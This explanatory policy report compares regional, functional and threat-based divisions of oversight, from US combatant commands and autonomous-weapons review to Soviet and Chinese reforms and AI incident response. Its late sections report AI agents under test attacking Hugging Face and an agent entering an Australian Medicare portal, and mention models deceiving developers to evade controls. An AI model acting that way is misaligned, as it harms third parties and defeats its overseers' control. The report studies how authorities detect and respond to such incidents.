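Responsibility for countering weapons of mass destruction is the closest the plan comes to a division by threat. Strategic Command, which also oversees the United States' own nuclear weapons, began coordinating work against the spread of such weapons in 2005. In January 2017 this task went to Special Operations Command, which was already tracking terrorist networks across many countries. Special Operations Command does not command every operation against these weapons. If Central Command finds a chemical weapons laboratory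 in its area, it normally runs the operation, and Special Operations Command helps fit it into a worldwide plan.

A state can also pose a threat in several regions. In December 2016 Congress required the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to advise on moving forces between commands when a threat crosses their boundaries. Officers call this role global integration. The Pentagon then prepared worldwide plans for its main opponents and named a commander to coordinate each plan. European Command coordinates the plan for Russia, Indo-Pacific Command the plans for China and North Korea, and Central Command the plan for Iran.

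This arrangement keeps the regional commands and also divides responsibility by threat. It probably helps most with planning. In a crisis, Indo-Pacific Command may still refuse to release a ship that European Command wants. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can recommend a transfer, but only the Secretary of Defense can order it. A coordinator with no superior to back him would be in roughly the same position as the Joint Deployment Agency.

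### How much harm the boundaries do

In the spring of 2021 two Iranian naval ships left the Persian Gulf, sailed around Africa and turned north through the Atlantic. American officials suspected they were carrying attack boats to Venezuela. In July the ships reached Saint Petersburg. They had passed through the areas of at least three commands (Central, Africa and European), and a delivery to Venezuela would also have involved Southern Command.

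India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, are a more serious example. India is in Indo-Pacific Command's area and Pakistan is in Central Command's. When the two countries fought for four days in May 2025, the American officers who knew their militaries best worked in different headquarters, one in Hawaii and one in Florida.

Neither case shows that the boundary caused harm. American forces followed the Iranian ships without apparent difficulty, and senior officials in Washington led the American diplomacy between India and Pakistan. The line between those two countries also has a reason. American military work with India is mostly about China, while work with Pakistan was for many years mostly about Afghanistan. If one command covered both India and Pakistan, the boundary would instead separate India from China or Pakistan from Afghanistan.

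Such cases can show where information has to cross a boundary, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails to. Outsiders seldom know, because the plan and most reviews of operations are secret. Crises that cross a boundary are also easier to notice and remember than the many that do not.

### The plan to cut eleven commands to eight

Having fewer, larger regions removes some boundaries. In December 2025 the Joint Staff, the Chairman's planning staff, was preparing such a plan, according to *Washington Post* reporting relayed in Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon considers major overhaul to merge military commands, cut generals*. A new International Command would absorb Central, European and Africa Commands, and an Americas Command would absorb Northern and Southern Commands. The other six commands would remain.

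Eleven commands form 55 pairs and eight form 28, so on a simple count the plan would remove almost half the possible links between commands. The examples above give a better idea of which links they would be:

- The Iranian voyage would have stayed within International Command, unless the ships had gone on to Venezuela.
- Iraq and Germany would have the same commander, so he could decide by himself whether to recommend warning Berlin about the server.
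- Egypt and Libya would have the same commander, as would Somalia and Yemen.
- India and Pakistan would still have different ones.

Some disagreements would remain, because someone inside International Command would still have to speak for Europe and someone else for the Middle East. But they would take their disputes to a general instead of the secretary, which should be faster. That general would also be responsible for more than a hundred countries, and in 2026 would have had to follow a war with Iran and a war in Ukraine at the same time. The head of European Command is also NATO's top military commander, a post that would be hard to combine with responsibility for the Middle East and Africa.

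Besides removing boundaries, officials wanted fewer four-star officers and a shift of resources toward the Western Hemisphere. One told the *Post* that the existing structure suffered from "decay". Chuck Hagel, a former secretary of defence, warned that merging too many commands would reduce the ability to deal with problems before they grow.

Planners also considered a more radical reform, which would put all the regional commands under one Operational Command and the other headquarters under a Support Command. They also tested a single task force for war, based in the Pentagon. According to Straight Arrow News, the task force did not do well, because officials worried about losing regional expertise and about a confusing handover of plans. A global command would remove every boundary between regions, but specialists in different countries, such as Pakistan and Peru, would then compete for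 one commander's attention.

A third possibility is to organise commands by mission or opponent. A China command could follow Chinese activity in the Pacific, Africa and Latin America without needing permission from other commands. This would remove the boundaries between regions, but commands would overlap within each region. A port in Peru might interest the China command, a command against drug trafficking and a command for disaster relief at once, and the Peruvian government would have to deal with three American generals.

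Members of Congress's armed services committees, including Republicans, complained that the Pentagon had told them too little about the plan to cut the commands. They added a provision to the annual defence bill that froze money for the reorganisation until the Pentagon reported on its costs and risks. The president and secretary would also have to approve the changes and write them into the Unified Command Plan.

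The merger had apparently not happened by December 2026. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) still counted eleven commands on 1 October. Smaller changes went ahead below that level. Peralta (2026), in *U.S. military quietly redraws command map in the Western Hemisphere*, reported that the Army had combined several headquarters into a Western Hemisphere Command in December 2025 and that in August Southern Command announced a new joint task force for the hemisphere. The Army can therefore serve both Northern and Southern Commands from one headquarters while the two commands remain separate. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Peralta that he saw these moves as organisational, not as preparation for war.

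### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026 the secretary of defence, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robotic weapons throughout the armed forces. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counted it as the twelfth combatant command. The department had previously considered cutting the number to eight.

The new command would be functional. Ryan writes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have its own staff, budget and power to buy equipment, and would support the regional commands. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also create a component, a headquarters that supplies its forces to the command. Special Operations Command already works much this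 way and can buy equipment that the services do not provide.

A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders are Owen West, who is on leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Vincent (2026) obtained their memo of 30 November and reported its deadlines in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The team is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, and the Pentagon is to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin limited operations by 1 October 2027.

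Reports differ on whether Congress must approve the new combatant command. Vincent writes that creating one requires a statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that its budget and buying powers may need legislation and the Senate must confirm a four-star commander. The second account fits better with how Trump restored Space Command in 2019. West and Strasiser seem to have prepared for a refusal, since they wrote that the secretary could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

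The Senate's armed services committee voted 18 to 9 on 12 June for a defence bill that would authorise a similar command, as MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reported. In October, only the Senate's version of the bill included the provision. Committee leaders in both chambers had cautioned in the spring against a change of this size without a clear strategy, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

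Uncertain funding is another obstacle. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027 for a group it intended to turn into the command, up from $225 million the year before. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the money to start the command depends on a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, and whose passage is in doubt. Republicans will find it harder to pass one after January, when Democrats take over both chambers.

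### A boundary drawn around a technology

The other functional commands cover a kind of work, such as moving supplies, while the Autonomous Warfare Command would cover a kind of equipment, which is a less stable basis. Drones are still a fairly distinct set of weapons, so the units that use them can be identified. But the Army already plans autonomous units in aviation, armour, artillery, supply and engineering, according to National Law Review. If most units eventually use autonomous systems, the command will overlap with all of them and no longer cover a distinct group of forces.

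A central command can still save work at the start. Ryan notes that Ukraine and Russia both created separate drone organisations during their war. But their drone forces fight mainly in one region, while the American command would have to serve several that need different equipment. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that West and Strasiser want each regional commander to choose his own mix of systems. This would suit the differences between the Pacific and Europe, but it makes testing harder. Testing each system alone will miss faults that appear only when two work together, and twelve systems make 66 pairs.

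The command may also test the systems it promotes. The Senate's version would give it authority over operational tests, in which troops try a weapon under realistic conditions. The commander's success would depend on getting many systems into use quickly, which would give him a reason to accept a doubtful result. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict. West and Strasiser promise that evidence from exercises and combat will decide which systems are kept. Combat does expose weapons that miss their targets, but it is a poor way to find a rare fault that makes a weapon attack the wrong people.

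### The review of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy last revised in 2023, sets the conditions for autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit weapons that find and attack targets without manual control. Under the directive, a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when troops use it. According to the primer, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to use the weapon, which can then operate without anyone approving each shot.

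Some of these weapons also need approval from senior officials. Under the earlier version of the directive, described by the Congressional Research Service (2022), the reviewers were the under secretary for policy, the Chairman, and the under secretary for either research or acquisition. The 2023 directive replaced the Chairman with the Vice Chairman and kept two reviews, one before development and one before the weapon enters use. The policy office therefore helps approve weapons that it does not buy or command.

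In June 2026 President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that a quick revision could put troops and allies at risk if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 policy, was less worried. He told Breaking Defense that an update had already been announced and that he saw more continuity than change.

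The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by December. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, which makes the existing review hard to judge from outside.

The armed forces have changed a related document. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes guidance from April 2026 in which AI systems are expected to start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This promise goes further than the directive, and the department could drop it without changing the directive.

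The department has also tried to remove limits set by developers. In January Hegseth told it to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons and sued after the administration tried to stop federal agencies from using the models, as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports. If vendors give up these limits, the Pentagon's own review becomes more important.

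### An armed boat in the Persian Gulf

Suppose Central Command sends autonomous armed boats to guard a shipping lane in the Persian Gulf in 2028. The Autonomous Warfare Command updated their software a week earlier. One boat mistakes a fishing vessel for an attacker and sinks it. The division of responsibility would probably look like this, although the Pentagon has not settled the new command's powers:

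| Decision | Who would probably make it |
|---|---|
| Buy the boats | The Navy, with the Autonomous Warfare Command |
| Approve the weapon for use | The senior reviewers, including the under secretary for policy |
| Update the software | The Autonomous Warfare Command or the Navy |
| Send the boats out and set rules for firing | Central Command |
| Investigate the sinking | Central Command, unless the secretary chooses someone else |

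Central Command is the supported commander and is accountable for using the boats in a busy fishing area, but its officers may have relied on test results for the old software. The Autonomous Warfare Command can reply that the boat it supplied worked in tests and that others chose where to use it, and the reviewers can reply that they approved a different version of the software.

The 2023 directive requires a new review if a change to a weapon is large enough. Someone has to judge whether a software update is that large, and the command that understands the update best is also the one that wants to send it out quickly. A simple precaution would be to let the reviewers decide and to require Central Command's consent before any update reaches boats in its area. Some updates would then arrive late, which could be dangerous if an enemy had just learned to deceive the old software. The secretary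 could authorise an emergency update in that case and record who asked for it.

Central Command would also be investigating an operation it ran. It has the logs and the witnesses, but it may be more willing to fault the software than its own orders. An investigator from outside both commands would be better placed to compare the software and the orders.

### Orders and regulation

All the officials in this example work under the secretary of defence, who can settle a dispute in an afternoon and dismiss an officer who ignores the decision. Civilian authorities can copy some of the military's arrangements, such as naming a supported authority for each kind of incident in advance and reviewing the division every two years. But these arrangements depend on somebody who can break a deadlock, which the four countries in the invented hospital case lack.

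Governments have sometimes deliberately left agencies without a common superior. European law requires data protection authorities to be independent so that a minister cannot order them to spare a favoured company. A secretary of AI oversight with Hegseth's power over commanders would make it easier to coordinate agencies, but also to stop an investigation.

A combatant commander also directs his own forces. He knows where they are and can order them to stop, and they have no right to appeal to a court. A regulator has to find out what a private company is doing, prove that it broke a rule, and defend the decision if the company sues. In this respect Central Command is more like the hospital that uses an AI agent than the authority that oversees the hospital. The closest military counterpart to a regulator is the senior review of autonomous weapons, in which officials check systems that others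 want to build and use, but these officials belong to the same department that wants the weapons.

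## How the Soviet Union and China moved between regional and functional control

The American commands have mostly redrawn one boundary at a time, whereas the Soviet Union reorganised most of its industry at once in 1957. It replaced a division by function with a division by region, then reversed the change eight years later. Because the party and the factories stayed largely the same, researchers can compare the two divisions within one state, which is rarely possible. China has moved control between higher and lower levels of government in smaller steps, and the data on those changes are better.

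### From ministries to regional councils

Since the first five-year plan of 1928, specialised ministries in Moscow had each managed one branch of industry, such as coal or machine tools, in every region. Each ministry guarded its own supplies. The CIA's *Developments in the Organization and Planning of Soviet Industry* (1961) describes how neighbouring factories under different ministries often had to go through Moscow to arrange even simple transactions.

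Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, proposed dividing industry by region instead. The Supreme Soviet's *Reform of Economic Administration*, the law of 10 May 1957, abolished 25 ministries and transferred their enterprises to regional economic councils, called sovnarkhozes. The official reason in the law was that nobody could efficiently manage the more than 200,000 enterprises and 100,000 construction projects from a few ministries. In the terms of Qian and colleagues, Soviet industry went from a U-form to an M-form. The ministries for aviation, shipbuilding and a few other industries remained responsible for planning and technical standards in their branches, even where their factories moved to the councils.

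Khrushchev had political reasons too. He was fighting for control of the party, and the reform moved power from the ministries to regional party secretaries. He also wanted those secretaries to compete, and told them that vigorous leadership would bring promotion.

The 105 councils began work on 1 July 1957. By 1961 the governments of the Soviet republics administered enterprises that produced 94 per cent of industrial output, up from 47 per cent in 1955. But the councils had less freedom than they appeared to have, because Gosplan, the central planning agency, took over many of the ministries' decisions on investment and supplies. The central supply plan covered about 6,000 goods in 1958 and more than 14,000 in 1961. The CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had replaced centralisation by branch of industry with centralisation by territory, and that each system worked partly because it used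 elements of the other.

### Localism and the return to ministries

Complaints of localism began almost at once. Councils supplied factories in their own regions while letting deliveries to other regions slip, and diverted money from projects that served several regions to purely local ones. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *M-form hierarchy with poorly-diversified divisions*, cite Soviet archives showing that investment without central approval doubled after the reform. In 1960 the Tatar region refused to cooperate with neighbouring Bashkiria on oil fields along their border, which raised Bashkiria's costs.

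The Soviet government first tried punishment. From April 1958, an official who missed deliveries to other regions without a valid reason could lose up to three months' pay, and repeat offenders risked prosecution. The CIA thought such campaigns probably discouraged the initiative Khrushchev had wanted to encourage. In 1962 Khrushchev merged councils into larger ones, much as Pentagon planners later proposed merging the regional commands.

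Later that year Khrushchev split the party's organisation into industrial and agricultural halves in more than half of the Russian regions. Many regional secretaries lost part of their power and stopped supporting him. Leonid Brezhnev removed him in October 1964 and restored the ministries in September 1965. The CIA expected the new arrangements to improve management only slightly.

Brezhnev had political reasons for returning to ministries, so the return is poor evidence that the councils had failed. *Khrushchev's Perestroika*, Ko's study of the reform in one Ukrainian region, argues that the reform need not have been abandoned. *Macroeconomic consequences of Khrushchev's economic reforms* compares Soviet growth with a trend estimated from other countries and suggests that giving up decentralisation made investment less efficient. It draws no firm conclusion, because the gap between Soviet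 growth and the trend may instead reflect changes in the comparison countries.

### Which regions did better under the councils

Markevich and Zhuravskaya used the reform to test a theory about competition between regions. The theory holds that a central government can compare the results of self-contained regions and promote the most successful leaders, so a leader earns promotion by running his own region well. If regions depend on each other, he can also earn it by withholding parts that a neighbouring region needs.

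Their data cover 85 Russian regions from 1951 to 1967, including years before, during and after the reform. To measure how varied a region's economy was, they squared the share of workers in each of 34 sectors, added up the squares and subtracted the total from 1. A region with all its workers in one sector would score 0, and one with workers spread evenly over ten sectors would score 0.9. The actual scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

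Markevich and Zhuravskaya first checked whether regional secretaries were competing. They scored each secretary's year as −1 for a demotion, 0 for no change and 1 for a promotion. Industrial growth made no clear difference to this score under the ministries. Under the councils, a secretary whose region grew 4 percentage points faster scored about 0.04 higher. They describe this as a five-percentage-point higher chance of promotion and a five-point lower chance of demotion, but the score implies that the two changes total only four or five points. That is still a large effect, because only about 5 per cent of secretaries were promoted in a typical year.

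They then compared how each region's growth changed under the councils, allowing for lasting differences between regions and for events that affected the whole country in a given year. More varied regions did better. If two regions' scores differed by 0.023 (one standard deviation), the more varied one gained about half a percentage point of growth a year relative to the other, or 3.2 points over the whole reform. Official growth averaged about 10 per cent a year.

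This method cannot show whether the councils raised growth overall, because every region got one at the same time. In a rougher calculation that uses long-run trends instead of yearly adjustments, the councils helped the most varied 45 per cent of regions and harmed the rest. Markevich and Zhuravskaya advise caution about that result because other things also changed during those years.

The finding fits the theory, but it does not prove that leaders held back their neighbours. A specialised region would also have slowed down if its main industry was doing badly across the country, and Markevich and Zhuravskaya do not separate the two explanations. The growth figures are also official ones, which secretaries had more reason to exaggerate once their careers depended on them. Markevich and Zhuravskaya also looked at secretaries who had attended the party's elite school in Moscow, where they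 could get to know each other. Specialisation seemed to do less harm in their regions, but the difference from other regions was not statistically significant.

Regional AI authorities are more like the specialised regions than the varied ones, because a system's developer, servers and users are often in different places. If a central government ranked its regional AI authorities by the number of cases they closed, an authority that could obtain a developer's records would have little reason to spend a week doing so for another authority's case.

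### China's double lines of control

Most local offices in China have two superiors. A city's environmental office, for example, belongs both to a vertical line (*tiao*), which runs up through the provincial office to the ministry in Beijing, and to a horizontal block (*kuai*), the government of its own city. Normally only one of the two can give the office binding orders and the other offers professional guidance, so the office knows whose order prevails.

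For a long time, local governments, which paid the staff and chose the director, issued most of the binding orders. Beijing therefore had to rely on reports from people who worked for the mayor.

Beijing has responded to localism several times by moving control upward, often only as far as the province. Mertha (2005), in *China's "Soft" Centralization*, found that this curbed localism somewhat, but that the divisions leading to corruption shifted from the boundaries between places to those between functions. Mertha explains that the provinces gained more than Beijing did because they received control of staff and budgets.

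### Who runs the air monitors

China's environmental monitoring is an example of what such a transfer can change. Since 2005 China has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, and until 2016 the cities' own environmental offices ran the official air monitors. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the equipment.

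In 2016 China's central government took over the running of nearly 1,500 monitoring stations from the cities. It divided the stations into 12 lots and gave two lots to each of six companies. Beijing paid the companies, and each one worked in several provinces, which officials hoped would stop it from growing close to any local government.

But the cities found another way to influence the companies. Cities buy monitoring equipment and services for places the national network does not cover, and they could buy from any of the six companies. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, compared each city's purchases from the company that ran its official monitors with its purchases from the other five, before and after the reform. Among cities and companies that did any business together, the chance of a contract in a given quarter was 12.5 per cent in 2015. After the reform,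 it rose by 16.6 percentage points more if the company ran the city's monitors than if it did not. Most of the increase came from cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

After a city signed such a contract, its official pollution readings fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but satellite estimates for the same places did not change significantly. Although only about 13 per cent of cities signed one, Fisman and colleagues estimate that these contracts account for about a fifth of the fall in reported fine-particle pollution across China in the year from November 2017.

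Enforcement changed too. Before the contracts, about 3 per cent of the polluting factories in the study received a penalty for air pollution in a given quarter. Afterwards the rate rose by 1.8 percentage points for factories 30 to 45 km from a monitor, though this result is only weakly significant. For factories within 15 km, which were larger and dirtier on average, the estimates imply a fall of about 0.4 points. Officials apparently felt less need to punish the factories whose emissions most affected the monitor readings.

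Fisman and colleagues could not isolate the reform's overall effect on pollution, so their results do not show that the cities should have kept the monitors. In *Informed Enforcement*, Axbard and Deng found that the earlier introduction of real-time monitors increased enforcement against local firms and reduced pollution. The effects were stronger where officials had little scope to manipulate the data.

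Between December 2016 and 2020, provinces introduced a second reform that moved control of monitoring and staff up a level. County governments had controlled the funding and key appointments of their environmental offices (Li et al., 2025). The reform made each county office a branch of the city office above it.

Huange Xu and colleagues, in *Environmental vertical management reform and data manipulation in the public sector*, compared official air pollution readings with satellite data for more than 200 cities. The official figures improved much more than the satellite figures between 2014 and 2015, but the two improved by similar amounts between 2018 and 2019. Their main statistical result is harder to interpret. They subtracted the monthly growth of pollution in the satellite data from its growth in the official data, and found that the reform lowered the difference by about 1.8 percentage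 points. They take this as a sign of less manipulation, but a lower value seems to mean that the official figures were improving faster than the air.

*Curbing elite capture or enhancing resources* uses national data and fieldwork in five provinces and finds that moving control of environmental offices upward can reduce air pollution. The improvement seems to come from weakening local interests' influence over those offices, since the reform did not give the offices more resources.

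### How China divides oversight of AI

China divides oversight of AI by both function and region. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also the office of a Communist Party commission, leads on AI services for the public. Other ministries issue rules jointly with it and enforce them within their own fields. Seven bodies, including the ministries responsible for education, industry and the police, issued the 2023 measures on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Four bodies issued the 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content.

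Joint rules let the ministries settle many disagreements before companies have to comply. They are less useful for deciding which agency should act first when one chatbot breaks several rules at once. Naming the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as lead authority helps with that.

Regional offices handle the first step when a company launches an AI service. A company that offers its own model to the public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if the service could influence public opinion. It applies through its provincial cyberspace office, which examines the application and forwards it for a national decision. A company that builds an app on a model already on the national list usually only has to register the app with the provincial office. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 national filings, and local offices registered 105 apps that year.

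Suppose a company in Guangdong builds a tutoring app on a model that a Beijing company has filed, and the model gives children dangerous advice. Guangdong's office can act against the app but has to ask the CAC to deal with the model. This resembles the European Union's division between models and the systems other companies build on them. The CAC can also warn the other provinces, whose offices may have registered apps with the same fault.

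Like the environmental offices, the provincial offices have two superiors. They follow the CAC on policy but belong to provincial party committees, which usually want local AI companies to succeed. A lenient province can do limited harm in a national filing because the CAC examines the model again. Registration has no such routine second check, so a weak provincial office is a greater risk there.

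China's rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner, have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published in December 2025 divided enforcement in the usual way, by region and by function. The CAC would coordinate enforcement nationally and local cyberspace offices would coordinate it in their own areas, while other departments would act within their fields. A provider with at least a million registered users, or 100,000 monthly users, would have to send a safety assessment to the cyberspace office of the province where it is based. That office would thus act as the home authority for the provider's users all over China.

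### What carries over to AI oversight

Soviet councils ran their own factories, as military commanders direct their own forces, whereas AI authorities oversee independent companies. A council could harm neighbouring regions by withholding steel, but a regulator is more likely to harm them by not acting against a local developer, which is harder to notice. Moscow and Beijing could also dismiss or transfer a regional official who failed, whereas the European Commission cannot replace Ireland's data protection commissioners and an American president cannot replace California's attorney general.

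The findings about reporting depend less on state ownership. If a government judges regional AI authorities by the number of incidents they report, some will probably find ways to report fewer. Outside monitors help only if they do not want other business from those they monitor. The first draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have required large AI developers to hire independent auditors. An auditor that also hoped to sell a developer consulting services would have the same conflict of interest as the Chinese monitoring companies. The obvious remedy is to ban such sales, but Fisman and colleagues point out that a similar ban in China might have discouraged companies from bidding for the monitoring work.

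Fisman and colleagues could recognise the suspicious readings only because satellites measured the same air. AI oversight has few such independent measurements. A second institute could repeat a sample of tests, and authorities could compare developers' reports with those they collect directly from people harmed by AI systems.

Reorganisation also risks leaving no capable authority in charge during the transition. In October 1965 a newspaper article, *Russia After Khrushchev*, reported that the regional councils had already lost their power but the new ministries did not yet exist. Gosplan was supposed to fill in, although it had no experience of running industry. A government that transfers AI oversight should leave the old authority in charge until the new one has the staff and legal powers to act.

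## Who responds when an AI incident crosses the lines of responsibility

However governments divide oversight, some incidents will involve several authorities at once. The response to such an incident has six stages. Somebody notices the harm (detection) and tells an authority (notification). Somebody then decides which authority leads. The authorities stop the harm (containment), work out what caused it (investigation) and tell the public what happened (publication). Each way of dividing oversight causes delays at different stages.

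| Stage | Division by region | Division by function | Division by threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The records that would reveal the incident may be abroad | Each sector may see too few reports to recognise a pattern | Early signs may look like an ordinary fault |
| Notification | A foreign developer may not know whom to tell | The first regulator to hear may not tell the others | Nobody knows whom to tell until they know the kind of danger |
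| Choice of lead | Countries have no common superior | A minister may have to choose between regulators | The list of threats settles it, unless the incident fits two of them or none |
| Containment | An authority can block a system only in its own territory | A sector regulator can give orders to deployers but often not to the developer | An authority used to pursuing attackers may have no power over a company |
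| Investigation | Evidence has to cross borders | Each regulator sees one part of the failure | Secrecy slows the sharing of evidence |
| Publication | Countries may wait for each other | Several partial reports may appear | Much of the report may stay secret |

The stages can overlap. In the invented case, where a hospital's AI agent broke into a freight company's network, the freight company can change its passwords before anyone has chosen a lead authority. A lead authority matters most when responders' aims conflict. Investigators want the company to leave its computers untouched until they have copied the evidence, while the people helping the company want to get its lorries moving again.

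### The American directive on cyber incidents

American agencies faced this conflict in ordinary hacking cases long before AI agents carried out break-ins. In July 2016 President Obama signed PPD-41, the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). MeriTalk reported at the time that his adviser Lisa Monaco said it would help answer a question she heard too often after attacks: "who do I call for help?"

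PPD-41 divides the response to a significant incident by kind of work. An incident is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to, for example, national security, the economy or public health. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads the investigation and tries to disrupt the attack. The Department of Homeland Security helps the victims repair their systems and warns others who may be at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gathers what the intelligence agencies know about the attacker.

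None of the three agencies can give orders to the others. For a significant incident, they form a joint group, called a cyber unified coordination group, and add agencies that know the affected sector. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) explains that a standing White House committee, the Cyber Response Group, coordinates policy above them. A victim can report to any of the agencies, because the first one to hear of an incident has to tell the others.

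### SolarWinds

The best-known test of PPD-41 began in December 2020, when the security firm FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update of SolarWinds' network management software. The United States later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers had received the update, and the attackers broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

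Choosing a lead took little time. FireEye's finding became public on 13 December, and Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the software the same day. By 16 December the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had formed a joint group, with support from the NSA. The agencies worked through this group until April 2021.

Detection had been much slower. The malicious update had been in circulation since the spring of 2020, and *Wired* reported in 2023 that Justice Department staff had noticed suspicious traffic from the software that May but had not realised how far the problem extended. The US Government Accountability Office found in a 2022 review of the response that agencies often had difficulty sharing information and did so slowly, and that some had kept too few records for investigators to use. It also found that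 a central forum and cooperation with private companies had helped. PPD-41 seems to have settled who was in charge, but it could not make agencies notice the attack or keep better logs.

No president has publicly revoked PPD-41, so it is probably still in force, but the offices it relies on have changed. In 2018 the White House abolished the post whose holder chaired the Cyber Response Group, although the annex allows for "an equivalent successor". CISA has shrunk, and in 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to fold the centre that handled the intelligence role into other parts of her office.

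An AI incident also fits PPD-41 awkwardly. The directive treats the attacker and the victim as separate parties, so one agency can pursue the attacker while another helps the victim. When a developer's own agent causes the incident, the developer may be the suspect, the best witness and the only party that can stop the agent. The FBI would need quick answers from a company it might later recommend for prosecution, and the company's lawyers would probably want to review each answer first.

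### Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and then acted to contain them, according to its technical report.

Hugging Face, the victim, therefore knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI, the developer, knew it was involved. During those days Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. A rule requiring the developer to notify the victim would not have shortened this delay, because OpenAI did not yet know it was involved.

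Probably no law required OpenAI to tell an authority once it knew. California's SB 53 makes developers of the most capable models report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If OpenAI's agents had done that, the company would have had to report it by 4 August. California keeps these reports out of its public records, so outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

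OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day. This was fast for such a complicated event, but the investigators were private organisations that depended on OpenAI for the records. Public investigators started later or worked out of public view. The FTC is investigating AI companies over incidents of this kind (Townhall, 2026), and a senator opened an inquiry in September.

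### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

Australia's case took far longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that pays most government benefits, runs the portal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, though it was already early morning on 19 June in Canberra.

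The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what. The dates below are Australian.

| Date | Event | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past test and training runs | OpenAI |
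| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a flaw | Services Australia |
| About 19 September | News reaches the offices that coordinate a response | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and her office, and the AI Safety Institute |

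The notice came on 10 September, 84 days after 18 June, and word reached the prime minister's office about nine days later. Of those 93 days, detection took up to 55, OpenAI's delay in telling anyone took at least 29, and the government's handling took nine.

Australia lets companies decide whether to disclose an incident like this, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, so OpenAI had no duty to report it. If Australia had applied California's deadline of 15 days from discovery, the notice would have been due by 27 August, or by 15 August under New York's 72-hour deadline. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 55 days, because both start only when the developer knows of the incident. To shorten that period, a law would have to make developers check promptly what their agents have done.

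The nine days the government took are the clearest example of a delay between authorities. Services Australia, a health and welfare agency, received the warning, but other bodies were responsible for AI and national cyber incidents. Its staff wanted to confirm the flaw before raising an alarm, which is reasonable for an ordinary tip from the public. They could still have told the coordinator on the first day that a major AI developer had reported its own agent. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a week before the government received formal notice, so contact between leaders evidently did not replace a proper reporting procedure.

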